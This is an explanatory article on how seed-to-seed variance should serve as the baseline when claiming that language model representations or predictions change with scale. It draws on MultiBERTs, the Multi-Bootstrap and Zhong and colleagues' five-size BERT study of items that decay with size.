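# Seed-to-seed variance as the baseline for claims that language model representations change with scale

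## Random seeds and the problem of one model per size

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its size is the number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters, that it contains. Researchers often compare a small model with a large one to find out what changes with scale, such as whether the large one separates nouns from verbs more cleanly inside its layers or spreads its activity over more dimensions. But two models of the same size, trained on the same text with the same settings, still differ if training uses different random numbers. Seed-to-seed variance measures how much such models differ. Many claims about scale compare one small model with one large model, and the difference between them might be no larger than the difference between two small models.

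### What a seed fixes

A random seed is the number from which a computer's random number generator starts, and it fixes the chance choices in a training run. In language model training, these are mainly the initial weights, the order of the training text, and the make-up of the batches, the groups of text sequences that the model processes between weight updates. How the seed affects the data depends on the software. The code used in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each seed produces different sequences as well as a different order.

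A run is one model trained from one seed. The runs share a training procedure, which consists of the architecture, size, data and optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights).

For some measures, differences between seeds persist even after billions of words of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy on standard benchmarks varied greatly from seed to seed, and substantial variation remained when the data order stayed fixed and only the initial weights changed. But scores on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, were relatively stable, as was the models' average success at predicting Wikipedia text. Seed variance therefore depends on both the measure and the procedure. A prediction loss that barely changes between seeds is little evidence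 of how much a probe's accuracy varies.

### Probes, geometry and circuits

Each layer of the model computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Claims about "representations" are claims about these vectors, called activations, or about the components that produce them.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a frozen model's activations to predict some property of the input. "Frozen" means that the model's own weights stay as they are while the classifier learns. Take the sentence "The dog barks". The probe receives the vector for "barks" and has to answer "verb". The part-of-speech probe of van der Wal and colleagues chooses among 51 such categories, using a weighted mix of the vectors from all layers. If it scores well on new sentences, a simple classifier can get at the part of speech from the activations. (Whether the model makes any use of that information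 is another matter.)

Representation geometry covers the distances and angles between activation vectors, and the subspaces they span. Suppose that in one run the vectors for "cat" and "dog" lie 2 units apart, and both lie 9 units from "treaty". A second run may have the same distances but different numbers in every position of every vector, because nothing in training ties a given position to a given meaning. Researchers therefore compare runs by their patterns of distance rather than their raw coordinates. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) does this by building a dissimilarity matrix for each run, a table of how far apart the model places every pair of inputs, and correlating one run's table with another's.

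A circuit is a set of attention heads and other components said to carry out one function together. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information to one token from others, weighting some more than others. The standard example of a circuit is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "Ada Okonkwo" and, some lines later, "Ada" again. One head, which attends to the preceding token, has already marked "Okonkwo" with the information that "Ada" came just before it. At the second "Ada", another head, the induction head, finds the marked token and makes "Okonkwo" a more likely continuation. The positions of such heads can change with the seed. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the preceding token in several seeds of a 14-million-parameter model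 and found that they tended to appear in either layer 3 or layer 4.

### One trained model and the procedure behind it

Anybody who downloads a model's weights can check the claim "This model has a previous-token head in layer 3". The broader claim that models trained this way grow a previous-token head in layer 3 is about the training procedure, and it may not hold for the next seed. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) call the trained model an artifact and argue that results from a single artifact do not automatically carry over to the procedure. Trott makes the same point in terms of sampling, treating the run as the sample and noting that the claim is usually about a population.

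A claim that larger models do X covers models that nobody has trained yet. This makes it a claim about training procedures, so its evidence has to come from multiple training runs. Studying a single model is enough when the question is only about that model. Someone auditing a commercial model, for example, doesn't need to know how it would have turned out with a different seed.

A simple model of the measurement helps here. For any number that a researcher computes from a trained model:

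> measure = mean for the size + deviation of this run + measurement noise

The mean for the size is the average value of the measure over all possible seeds, with the rest of the procedure held fixed. The deviation of this run is this model's value minus that average. Over all seeds, the deviations average to zero and their variance is the seed variance. Its square root is the seed standard deviation, which van der Wal and colleagues also use to quantify stability. Measurement noise comes from the analysis, through the probe's random starting weights, the seed of any fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), and the choice of test items. It would exist even if there were only one model. Sellam and colleagues faced several of these sources at once when they studied how BERT, a widely used language model, links pronouns to the people they refer to. They trained five classifiers on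 each frozen model, each classifier from its own seed, to separate variation between classifiers from variation between models.

(The mean for the size also absorbs whatever the instrument does consistently at that size. Larger models usually have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more inputs to work with, and no number of extra runs will remove that advantage.)

Now take one run at each of two sizes and subtract:

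> observed gap = difference between the size means + difference between the two run deviations + noise

Adding test items and training more probes from different starting points will push measurement noise towards zero, but won't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the random seed. With one model per size, the remaining difference between two sizes is the sum of both effects, and any split between them fits the data equally well.

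In a hypothetical example, a probe scores 91.0% on the small model and 92.4% on the large one, over 100,000 test words. The margin of error from the choice of words is below 0.2 points for each score, so that choice is unlikely to explain the gap. But suppose that scores are normally distributed across seeds, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 point at both sizes. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and seed variance alone produces a gap at least as large as the one observed in about one comparison in three. Increasing the test set to 100 million words would not change that proportion.

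The same problem occurs in real experiments. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry built by fine-tuning. There, "size" means the number of training examples rather than parameters, but the same reasoning applies. With the seed fixed at 42, going from 2,000 to 2,348 examples changed the score by −0.010, with a confidence interval from −0.020 to −0.001. The interval excludes zero, so the effect is significant by the usual standard, but it disappeared with new seeds. For the longer step from 2,000 to 2,600 examples, four seeds gave changes of −0.001, +0.005, −0.001 and −0.014, which differ in sign. The confidence interval accounted only for the choice of test items, not for variation between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), also a fine-tuning study, gives rough estimates of both sources of error: a benchmark of 1,000 items implied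 a margin of ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

A paper that reports results over several seeds may not have trained several models, because seeds also control other sources of randomness. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examines 11 released models, from 124 million to 14 billion parameters, and repeats its classification experiments with three seeds. Those seeds control how the data are split into training and test sets and how the models sample text. The standard deviation of the probe's score stays under 0.02 for ten of the models, which is good evidence that the analysis is steady. It does not measure variation between training runs, since each of the 11 models is a single run. The repeats are adequate for comparing two methods on these particular models, but using them to support a claim about size would be pseudoreplication, which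 means counting repeated measurements of one run as independent runs.

With one run per size, a long series of model sizes gives more information about seed variance than a pair does. If ten sizes fall close to a smooth curve, the scatter around the curve gives a rough estimate of the seed standard deviation. This assumes that the true curve is smooth, and it cannot support a claim about a jump at one particular size, where a real jump and a run with an unusual seed look the same.

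Studies that train one run per size usually do so to save compute. The 3-billion-parameter experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) consumed about 1.07 trillion tokens, too many to repeat every configuration, so the study added seeds only for the configuration its conclusions relied on most. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) calls retraining at every scale "computationally prohibitive" and checks three seeds at one small setting. This kind of check gives a seed standard deviation at one size, and the reader has to assume it holds at the others.

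### Two questions with different baselines

"Do representations change with scale?" can mean two things, and the baseline for one is no use for the other.

One kind of claim about scale concerns level, meaning whether a single number measured for each model, such as probe accuracy or the number of dimensions that the activations occupy, changes as models grow. The baseline for such a claim is the standard deviation of that number across seeds at one model size.

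A study can also ask whether two models of different sizes are less alike than two models of the same size. A common measure for comparing a pair of models is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of their activations on the same inputs from 0 to 1 and is unaffected by rotation or uniform rescaling. If a small and a large model score 0.8, and two small models trained from different seeds also score 0.8, the comparison shows no effect of size. If two small models instead score 0.98, and two large ones do too, size accounts for much of the difference between the small and the large model. A study with one model per size has no same-size pairs to score, so it cannot tell these cases apart.

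The HALDETECT study compared nine new runs, three at each training-set size, and measured how far each pair overlapped in the items they got wrong (shared errors divided by all errors that either run made). The average overlap was 0.566 for runs of different sizes and 0.598 for runs of the same size. The first figure alone can't show how much size influences which mistakes a model makes, because runs of the same size also differ in their errors. A permutation test checks the gap between the two figures by shuffling the size labels to produce a null distribution, the spread of gaps expected if size made no difference. A gap as large as the observed one would appear about one time in ten under that distribution (p = 0.10).

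Pairs of runs are not independent samples, because each run appears in many pairs. Ten runs of one size make 45 pairs but are only ten independent trainings. Ten runs at each of two sizes make another 100 pairs between the sizes, from only twenty trainings. *Predictive and feedback signals* accounts for this in its 45 pairs by leaving out one whole model at a time when it computes confidence intervals.

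Whether larger models score higher on a measure and whether they differ in kind from smaller ones are separate questions. Two sizes might reach the same probe accuracy with quite different geometry, or the same geometry might support a slightly better probe in the larger model. Trott examined both questions using the same runs, with nine seeds at each of four sizes. Attention to the preceding token rose earlier in training, more steeply and to a higher peak in larger models. The training curves of two runs correlated at 0.99 on average within a size and 0.95 between sizes. Size made a difference by both standards, although the 0.95 would have been hard to interpret without the 0.99 for comparison.

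### The standardised size difference

For questions of level, one figure puts the effect of size and the effect of the seed on a common scale:

> standardised size difference = (mean at the larger size − mean at the smaller size) ÷ seed standard deviation

If mean probe accuracy rises from 90% to 92% between two model sizes, the standardised size difference is 4 when the seed standard deviation is 0.5 points and 1 when it is 2 points. Assuming accuracy is normally distributed with equal spread at both sizes, a randomly chosen large run scores higher than a randomly chosen small one more than 99% of the time if the standardised difference is 4, but only about 76% of the time if it is 1. In the second case, nearly a quarter of studies with one run per size would find the smaller model more accurate.

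A small number of runs gives a poor estimate of the denominator. With three seeds, the usual 95% interval for a mean extends 4.30 standard errors either side, compared with 1.96 when the spread is known. The spread may also differ between sizes. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that runs disagree less in their predictions as models grow. When the two spreads differ, the sensible denominator is the square root of the average of the two variances, with both variances reported alongside it. Later sections give the standardised size difference wherever the published data allow it.

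### Which repeated runs exist

Anyone who cannot afford to train many models depends on a few public suites.

MultiBERTs, from Sellam and colleagues, consists of 25 runs of BERT-Base, all of one size.

Mistral, a project of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, trained GPT-2 at 124 million and 355 million parameters, with five runs using different seeds at each size. Each run has 610 checkpoints saved over 400,000 training steps (Stanford CRFM, 2021). Numerical overflow crashed earlier attempts, and the team warned that some of the finished runs might still have "structural flaws". *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) excludes seed 21 because of a known problem with the larger model trained from it, leaving four runs per size.

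The Pythia family of models originally had one run per size. PolyPythias adds nine seeds at each of five sizes, making ten runs each at 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

Michaelov and colleagues also released their own suite, with six seeds for each of three architectures at roughly 130 to 170 million parameters. It suits comparisons between architectures better than comparisons between sizes. Pythia's larger models, at 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, have only one run each.

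## MultiBERTs: 25 BERT models of one size and a bootstrap over seeds

BERT learns to predict hidden words from the surrounding text. Its Base version has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. When Sellam and colleagues released MultiBERTs in 2021, most published findings about BERT came from a handful of downloadable models. They trained 25 new models with close to the original recipe, changing only the seed, which controlled both the initial weights and the order of the training text. Each run took two million steps, with 256 text sequences per step, and lasted about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. For five of the runs, the team also saved the weights at 28 intermediate checkpoints. This gives 165 sets of weights from only 25 independent runs, since all the checkpoints of a run share its seed.

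### A steady score and a scattered one from the same models

The paper's main case study is about gender bias in coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Sellam and colleagues used a probe, a two-layer network, to predict from each run's activations whether a pronoun refers to a particular person in the sentence. They trained the probe on OntoNotes, a collection of annotated text, and tested it on Winogender, which has 720 template sentences about 60 occupations. In a sentence like "The engineer told the client that she needed more time", the probe must predict whether "she" refers to the engineer.

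Each probe was measured on accuracy and bias correlation. To compute the bias correlation, they scored each of 60 occupations by how much more readily the probe links it to pronouns of one gender than of the other, then correlated these scores with the occupations' actual gender balance in US labour statistics. A correlation of zero means that the scores have no linear relation to the actual gender balance, and higher values mean that they follow it more closely.

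Accuracy hardly moved between seeds, at 62.6 ± 1.2%. The bias correlation ran from about 0.1 to about 0.7.

To see how much of that scatter came from the probes themselves, Sellam and colleagues averaged the five probes they had trained on each run, which gave scores of 0.45 ± 0.11. The team then ignored which run each probe belonged to and averaged random groups of five, which gave 0.45 ± 0.05. If the pretraining seed made no difference, the two spreads would match. Squaring them gives a ratio of about 4.8, and the highest possible ratio with five probes per run is 5, which would mean that the probe's own seed contributed nothing. Taken at face value, the figures assign about 96% of the variance of a single score to the pretraining seed. (They carry only two decimals, so anything from about two thirds upwards is compatible with them.)

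The team also trained 25 probes on each of five runs. Seed 0 averaged 0.368 and seed 1 averaged 0.571, a difference of 0.203 with p = 0.009. These two models have the same size, architecture and training text. If one had been larger, the same gap and p-value would have looked like good evidence that bias changes with scale.

Accuracy may vary less between runs than measured gender bias, even though both come from the same probes, partly because accuracy ignores where the errors fall. Suppose two runs each get 14 of 24 sentences about nurses and engineers right. In one run the correct answers are mostly "she" for the nurse and "he" for the engineer, and in the other they split evenly between the genders. The two runs have the same accuracy, but only the first looks strongly biased. Training the probe rewards correct links, which pulls all the runs towards similar accuracy, but it doesn't reward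 any particular pattern of errors. This explanation fits the numbers, although the study did not test it.

The runs also share most of their right and wrong answers. If 25 models each answered 720 unrelated questions with a 62.6% chance of success, luck alone would spread their scores by 1.8 points, more than the 1.2 that Sellam and colleagues observed. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, found the same overlap in fine-tuned versions of the 25 runs. On SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, all 25 models classified the same 82% of the items correctly, so those items add nothing to the spread. Shared answers don't reduce the spread of the bias correlation in this way, since it depends on 60 scores, each from about a dozen sentences.

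Accuracy is not always stable across seeds. Using a single fine-tuning seed, Knopov and Shvai found a seed standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points on MNLI and 0.5 on SST-2, but 6.1 on RTE, even though RTE, like MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another. RTE has only 277 test items, but the choice of items would account for at most about a fifth of its variance between runs. Fine-tuning on RTE is known to be unstable, and the 6.1 figure partly reflects that instability. Even for accuracy alone, the seed standard deviation across the same 25 models therefore differs by a factor of about thirty between tasks.

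### Resampling seeds and test items together

To put error bars on such results, Sellam and colleagues introduced the Multi-Bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary over repeated experiments by redrawing from the data already collected. The Multi-Bootstrap redraws the seeds as well as the test items:

1. Draw 25 seeds from the 25 available, with replacement, so that some come up more than once and others not at all.
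2. Draw as many test items as the test set contains, also with replacement, and use this one draw for every seed.
3. Compute the measure for each drawn seed on the drawn items, and average over the seeds.
4. Repeat many times (1,000 in the Winogender study). The spread of these averages estimates the error of the original average.

Here is a toy case with three seeds and four items, where 1 marks a correct answer:

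| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Seed B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Seed C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The average accuracy is 0.67. Suppose the first redraw picks seeds A, A and C, and items 1, 1, 2 and 4. On those items, seed A scores 1.00 and seed C scores 0.75, so the average is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75) ÷ 3 = 0.92. Another redraw might give 0.50. A thousand redraws give the researcher a distribution of averages that reflects variation from both seeds and items.

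When each run has several probes, the bootstrap averages over them within each resample. This avoids pseudoreplication, in which five probes on one run would count as five runs. For the bias correlation, MultiBERTs resamples whole occupations instead of sentences, because the correlation has one data point per occupation.

To test whether a change raises a score, the researcher computes the difference between the two procedures' scores in each redraw. The p-value is the share of redraws in which the difference is negative (or positive, if the claim is that the change lowers the score).

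### Three designs, and the one that fits a comparison of sizes

The redraws work differently depending on how the two sets of models are related, and Sellam and colleagues distinguish three designs.

The fixed-baseline design compares the 25 runs with a single number, such as human performance or the score of one published model, so only the runs and the test items vary. The MultiBERTs paper uses this design to compare its models with the original BERT on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test. The new runs were better by 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points (95% interval). But the original BERT is one run, and its score differs by an unknown amount from the average over seeds, so the result applies only to that run. A study that compares several small runs with one large run has the same limitation.

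The paired design suits a change that starts from an existing run. Sellam and colleagues trained each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns, a technique called counterfactual data augmentation. This paired each original model with a descendant. The bootstrap uses the same redrawn seeds for both groups, so much of the variation due to the seed cancels. The average bias correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, a change of −0.162 with p = 0.001, while accuracy barely changed (0.626 to 0.623, p = 0.210). The fall in bias correlation is only about 1.5 times the spread between seeds, and the two groups overlapped, with the treated models scoring between 0.0 and 0.4, so comparing each model with its own descendant made the effect much easier to see.

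The unpaired design is for models with no such link, so the bootstrap draws seeds separately for each group. The team trained another 25 models from scratch on the pronoun-swapped text and compared them with the 25 that had received it only at the end of training.

A comparison between sizes is unpaired. To see what that costs, take the variance of a difference between two averages:

> variance of difference = variance of average A + variance of average B − 2 × covariance of A and B

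Pairing helps because the covariance is positive, so the last term removes some of the error. A small run and a large run can't be paired because their weight matrices have different shapes. Even with the same seed, they start from different weights, and neither is derived from the other. They might still see the training text in the same order, depending on the software, which could create a little covariance, but the unpaired design sets it to zero. Sellam and colleagues regard this as safe because ignoring a positive covariance makes the error estimate too large, and they see little reason to expect a negative one. Both sizes can still answer the same test items, and each redraw should use the same items for both.

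Without pairing, none of the seed variance cancels out of the comparison. If two model sizes both had the Winogender spread of 0.11, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 0.16 from seeds alone, which is as large as the effect of the extra training.

The unpaired Winogender comparison also shows what happens when an analysis leaves out one source of error. Sellam and colleagues ran it three ways:

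| Redrawn | Change in bias correlation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

Training on swapped text from the beginning seems to reduce bias a little further, but the full analysis can't rule out chance. The difference appears highly significant if the 60 occupations are held fixed, and is right at the usual significance threshold if the seeds are held fixed instead.

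If the bootstrap distributions are roughly normal, these p-values imply standard errors of about 0.03 from the seeds, 0.04 from the occupations and 0.06 from both together. So with 25 runs on each side, the limited number of occupations added more uncertainty than the seeds did, and writing test sentences about other jobs would have helped more than training more models. With one run per size, the seeds become the larger source of uncertainty, because their standard error is five times as large, about 0.14.

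### Where the bootstrap fails with few seeds

Sellam and colleagues prove that the Multi-Bootstrap gives the right distribution of errors in the limit, under several assumptions:

- The seeds are independent draws, and so are the test items.
- The measure is an average of one value per test item.
- These values have finite variance, both overall and within a seed or an item.
- The number of seeds and the number of items both grow without bound, in a fixed proportion.

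Accuracy meets the theorem's requirements on the measure because each item's score is 0 or 1. The bias correlation does not, because a correlation isn't an average over items. The team conjectures that the result extends to measures that behave like averages in large samples, which probably include correlations. The p-values for bias therefore depend on that conjecture, not on the theorem. The proof gives no rate of convergence, so it offers no guarantee for any particular number of seeds.

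For small numbers there is a known error, and it runs in the dangerous direction. The bootstrap treats the observed seeds as if they were the whole population and measures their spread around their own average. That average is always at least as close to them as the true one is, in total squared distance. As Knopov and Shvai note, the variance therefore comes out too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n for n seeds, and the standard error by the square root of that:

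> bootstrap standard error ≈ √((n − 1)/n) × correct standard error

The factor is 0.98 with 25 seeds, 0.95 with ten, 0.89 with five, 0.82 with three and 0.71 with two. It applies to the part of the error that comes from seeds, and multiplying that part by √(n/(n − 1)), where n is the number of seeds, corrects it.

Even with the correction, the bootstrap interval doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from a few seeds. For two sizes with five runs each and equal spread, a 95% interval that accounts for this uncertainty extends 2.31 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. Combined with the factor of 0.89, this makes the bootstrap interval about three quarters as wide as it should be when most of the error comes from variation between seeds.

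Knopov and Shvai simulated comparisons between two training methods to measure how often a nominal 95% interval contains the true difference (its coverage). Their two-level bootstrap, like the Multi-Bootstrap, resamples both runs and shared test items. When seed variance dominated, coverage was 84% with two runs per method and 94–95% with five to eight. When the runs also agreed more closely on individual items, coverage was 73% with two runs and only 90% with five. Resampling only the items gave coverage of about 53% at the largest seed variance, regardless of the number of runs.

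Bootstrap intervals can also be too wide. Some noise is specific to a combination of seed and item, as when one run does unusually badly on one sentence. The bootstrap redraws seeds and items separately, which counts this noise about three times. In simulations where this noise dominated, the intervals were too wide and contained the true value 98–100% of the time. A researcher with few seeds therefore can't tell whether an interval is too narrow or too wide without knowing which source of error is larger.

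In one of their own comparisons, Sellam and colleagues used only five seeds to test whether two million training steps are better than one million. They report a gain of 0.7 points on MNLI with p < 0.001, and no clear difference on two other tests. If all five runs improved with longer training, every resample of the seeds would also show an average gain, so resampling seeds alone would give a p-value of zero. A test that flips the signs of the five differences in every possible way, and assumes only that their distribution is symmetric, can't give a p-value below 1 in 32, or 0.03. The gain may well be real, but five pairs are weak support for a p-value below 0.001.

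### Later studies of the same runs

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, probed the five runs that have intermediate checkpoints. The earliest released checkpoint, at step 20,000, already scored close to the final level on many tasks, so they retrained from the same five starting points and saved 29 earlier checkpoints for each. They then trained linear probes on all 290 checkpoints for nine tasks, including parts of speech, named entities, coreference and sentiment. Each probe learned how much weight to give each layer, so the results included both a score and the depth at which the information was easiest to read.

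Scores and depths differed only slightly between the five seeds. Part of that stability has little to do with what the models learned, because some of each run's score doesn't depend on training. Even before training, probes scored above 60% on parts of speech and coreference, probably because a probe can memorise which words usually carry which label. To separate out this effect, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels together with the probe, relative to the untrained model. On this measure, the representations of parts of speech kept improving after the score had levelled off.

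The directions that the probes read from, however, differed widely between seeds. A linear probe picks out a subspace, a small set of directions among the 768 dimensions, and the angle between two subspaces runs from 0° if they coincide to 90° if they are orthogonal. At the same training step, the subspaces from different seeds were more than 80° apart. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the information sits at a consistent depth but that its representation within the layers can vary substantially.

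The angles support a weaker claim than that. Two runs can have the same geometry but differ in every coordinate, which would make the angle between their subspaces large. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost always within about 4° of perpendicular, so an angle above 80° may mean only that the runs use unrelated coordinates. Showing that they differ in more than their coordinates would require a measure that ignores rotation, such as CKA. The retrained checkpoints are more informative because they shared their initial weights with the official ones but saw slightly different text. Their subspaces were only about 60° apart, so initial weights evidently still affect the coordinates after training. These angles can't be used to compare models of different widths, since the angle between a direction in 768 dimensions and one in 1,024 is undefined.

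In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) also measured gender bias in the same five runs, but without a probe. They had each model fill the gap in sentences such as "___ is a nurse" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she", for 923 professions. For each run, they averaged the ratios over the checkpoints from the second half of training. The scores from two seeds correlated at only about 0.60. If each run's scores combine a part shared by all runs with a part specific to that run, the specific part accounts for around 40% of the variation between professions. Averaging over checkpoints did not remove it, because all the checkpoints of a run come from one seed. The ratios also kept shifting within a run after the training loss had flattened, so the choice of stopping point adds further variation.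 The measure is cruder than the Winogender probe, with one short template for each profession, but it also shows that bias readings depend heavily on the seed.

Both of these studies had five runs, which give only a rough estimate of the spread across seeds. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true seed standard deviation is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With all 25 runs, it is 0.8 to 1.4 times the estimate, which is a good reason to use the full set when a study needs only the final models.

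The 25 MultiBERTs runs all use one model size, so they can't show whether the average result or the variation between seeds changes with size. The seed also changes both the initial weights and the data order, so the suite can't separate their effects. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tried to extend their probing analysis beyond one architecture by using larger models with public checkpoints, but found that performance had already levelled off by the earliest available checkpoint. Van der Wal and colleagues later applied the same probing method to a suite with several model sizes and ten seeds per size.

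## Five BERT sizes with ten seeds each: separating size from noise in predictions

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, trained BERT at five sizes with ten pretraining seeds at each. They measured the models' predictions rather than their representations, but they used the variation between seeds to estimate how large a difference between sizes would appear if size had no effect.

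The team fine-tuned each of the 50 pretrained models five times, with a new fine-tuning seed each time, on three tasks: MNLI, SST-2 and QQP, which asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Each size therefore has 50 fine-tuned runs per task. To save compute, the models saw sequences of 128 tokens instead of 512, for twice as many steps. Pretraining still took about 3,840 hours on eight-core TPUs. On MNLI, BASE and LARGE ended up two to three points below the original BERT release, but accuracy still rose with every increase in size:

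| Size | Layers | Vector length | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation of accuracy | Disagreement, same pretraining seed | Disagreement, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINI | 4 | 256 | 74.3% | 0.2 | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| SMALL | 4 | 512 | 76.7% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| MEDIUM | 8 | 512 | 78.9% | 0.3 | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| BASE | 12 | 768 | 81.2% | 0.2 | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| LARGE | 24 | 1,024 | 83.8% | 0.2 | 8.6% | 10.1% |

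Disagreement here is the share of items that one run gets right and the other gets wrong. Figures below are for MNLI unless another task is named.

### A steady average over unsteady items

Accuracy rises by about 2.5 points from BASE to LARGE, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standardised size difference is therefore about 13, though it could be anywhere from 10 to 17 because the 0.2 is rounded. With a difference this large, one run per size would have been enough to show that LARGE is more accurate.

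Individual items are much less stable than the average, where the effect of size is clear. Two BASE runs with different pretraining seeds disagree on 10.6% of items, so each run beats the other on about 5.3%. In Zhong and colleagues' simplest comparison of LARGE with BASE, LARGE was worse on 4.5% of items and better on 7%. A second BASE run would have been worse than the first on slightly more than 4.5%, so that figure alone doesn't show that scale made any answers worse.

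There is still some effect of size in the item-level figures. BASE and LARGE disagree on 11.5% of items in total, compared with an average of about 10.4% for two runs of the same size. For independent runs, a little algebra gives the excess a meaning:

> disagreement between sizes − average disagreement within sizes = average over items of (accuracy at the larger size − accuracy at the smaller size)²

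An item's accuracy is the share of runs that get it right. An excess of about 1.1 points implies that this share typically differs by about 0.1 (the square root of 0.011) between BASE and LARGE. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* found a similar contrast when varying training-set size instead of model size. Scores varied by less than 0.004 within a training-set size, but runs that differed only in their seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions. The three runs trained on 2,000 examples all missed the same 27 items, but all nine runs, across all training-set sizes, missed 18 of those.

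Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that the average stays steady because a run's errors on different items are nearly independent and mostly cancel. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times. One test photograph was classified correctly by 36.2% of the runs and another by 60.7%. If these results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Over the whole test set, independence would give a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

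For BASE, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.23 points over the 10,000 items of the original MNLI development set, or 0.09 over the 60,000 items Zhong and colleagues had after adding 50,000 from the training data. Either way, most of the item-level noise cancels. Jordan found exceptions where training was unstable and where the test data differed in kind from the training data. Measures that don't average over many nearly independent items, such as the gender-bias correlation in the MultiBERTs study, don't benefit from this cancellation.

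### A null distribution built from the seeds

Zhong and colleagues asked whether larger models do worse on some items even after accounting for variation between seeds. They call an item "decaying" if its accuracy, averaged over all possible seeds, is lower at the larger size. With only ten seeds per size, some items will appear to decay by chance, so the team needed to know how many.

They split the runs in half. Group A gets five small and five large runs, and group B gets the other five of each. The two groups have the same make-up, so on every item their expected difference is zero, and whatever difference appears is noise from the seeds. (The MultiBERTs bootstrap also draws on the seeds, but to put an error bar on an average.)

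Here is a toy version with four runs per size and four items. Group A contains the first two runs of each size, and 1 marks a correct answer:

| Item | Small runs | Large runs | Large minus small | Group A minus group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 0 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 | +0.75 | +0.25 |

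On item 1, all the small runs are right and all the large ones are wrong. Mixing the sizes cancels this difference, because each group gets two small runs and two large ones. On item 3, size makes no difference, but the split happens to put most of the correct runs in group B.

Now choose a threshold, say −0.5, and count. Two of the four items have a large-minus-small difference of −0.5 or lower, and one of the four has a null difference that low. Subtracting gives 50% − 25% = 25%, which is the estimate of the share of items that really decay. (Four items are far too few for the number to mean anything.)

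The theorem behind this subtraction holds for any threshold t, provided that the runs are independent:

> true share of decaying items ≥ expected value of [share with observed difference ≤ t − share with null difference ≤ t]

The proof takes one item at a time. If the item really decays, it adds 1 to the count on the left and at most 1 on the right, so it can't break the inequality.

Suppose instead that the larger models are at least as good on the item. The observed difference is the large runs' average minus the small runs' average. The null difference is computed the same way after swapping half of the large runs with half of the small runs. The swap tends to lower the first average and raise the second, or leave them unchanged. The null difference therefore falls below t at least as often as the observed one, and the item contributes zero or less to the right-hand side.

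Because the argument adds up expectations item by item, the items needn't be independent of one another.

Zhong and colleagues compared MINI with LARGE and found that 4.22% of items passed a threshold of −0.4, against 0.35% under the null. At least about 3.9% of items therefore decay, while overall accuracy rises by about ten points. Across the three tasks, the lower bound on the share of items that decay ranges from 1% to 4%.

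Part of this decay comes from bad labels. The first author labelled a sample by hand without knowing which items were decaying. Among the MNLI items where LARGE did worse by at least 0.9, he judged 66% of the labels correct, compared with 86% in the rest of the data. But some of the decaying items are correctly labelled and surprisingly easy. MINI almost always predicts that "He stopped moving so quickly" follows from "He slowed", while LARGE almost never does. The team found no pattern that explains these items.

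The lower bound can be too high for two reasons. First, Zhong and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the highest bound, which biases it upwards. They estimate this bias at no more than about 10% of the bound, although it reaches 15% in their simulations for BASE against LARGE. Second, the theorem holds only for the expected value of the bound, so a single experiment can overshoot the true share by chance, and the theorem provides no confidence interval or p-value.

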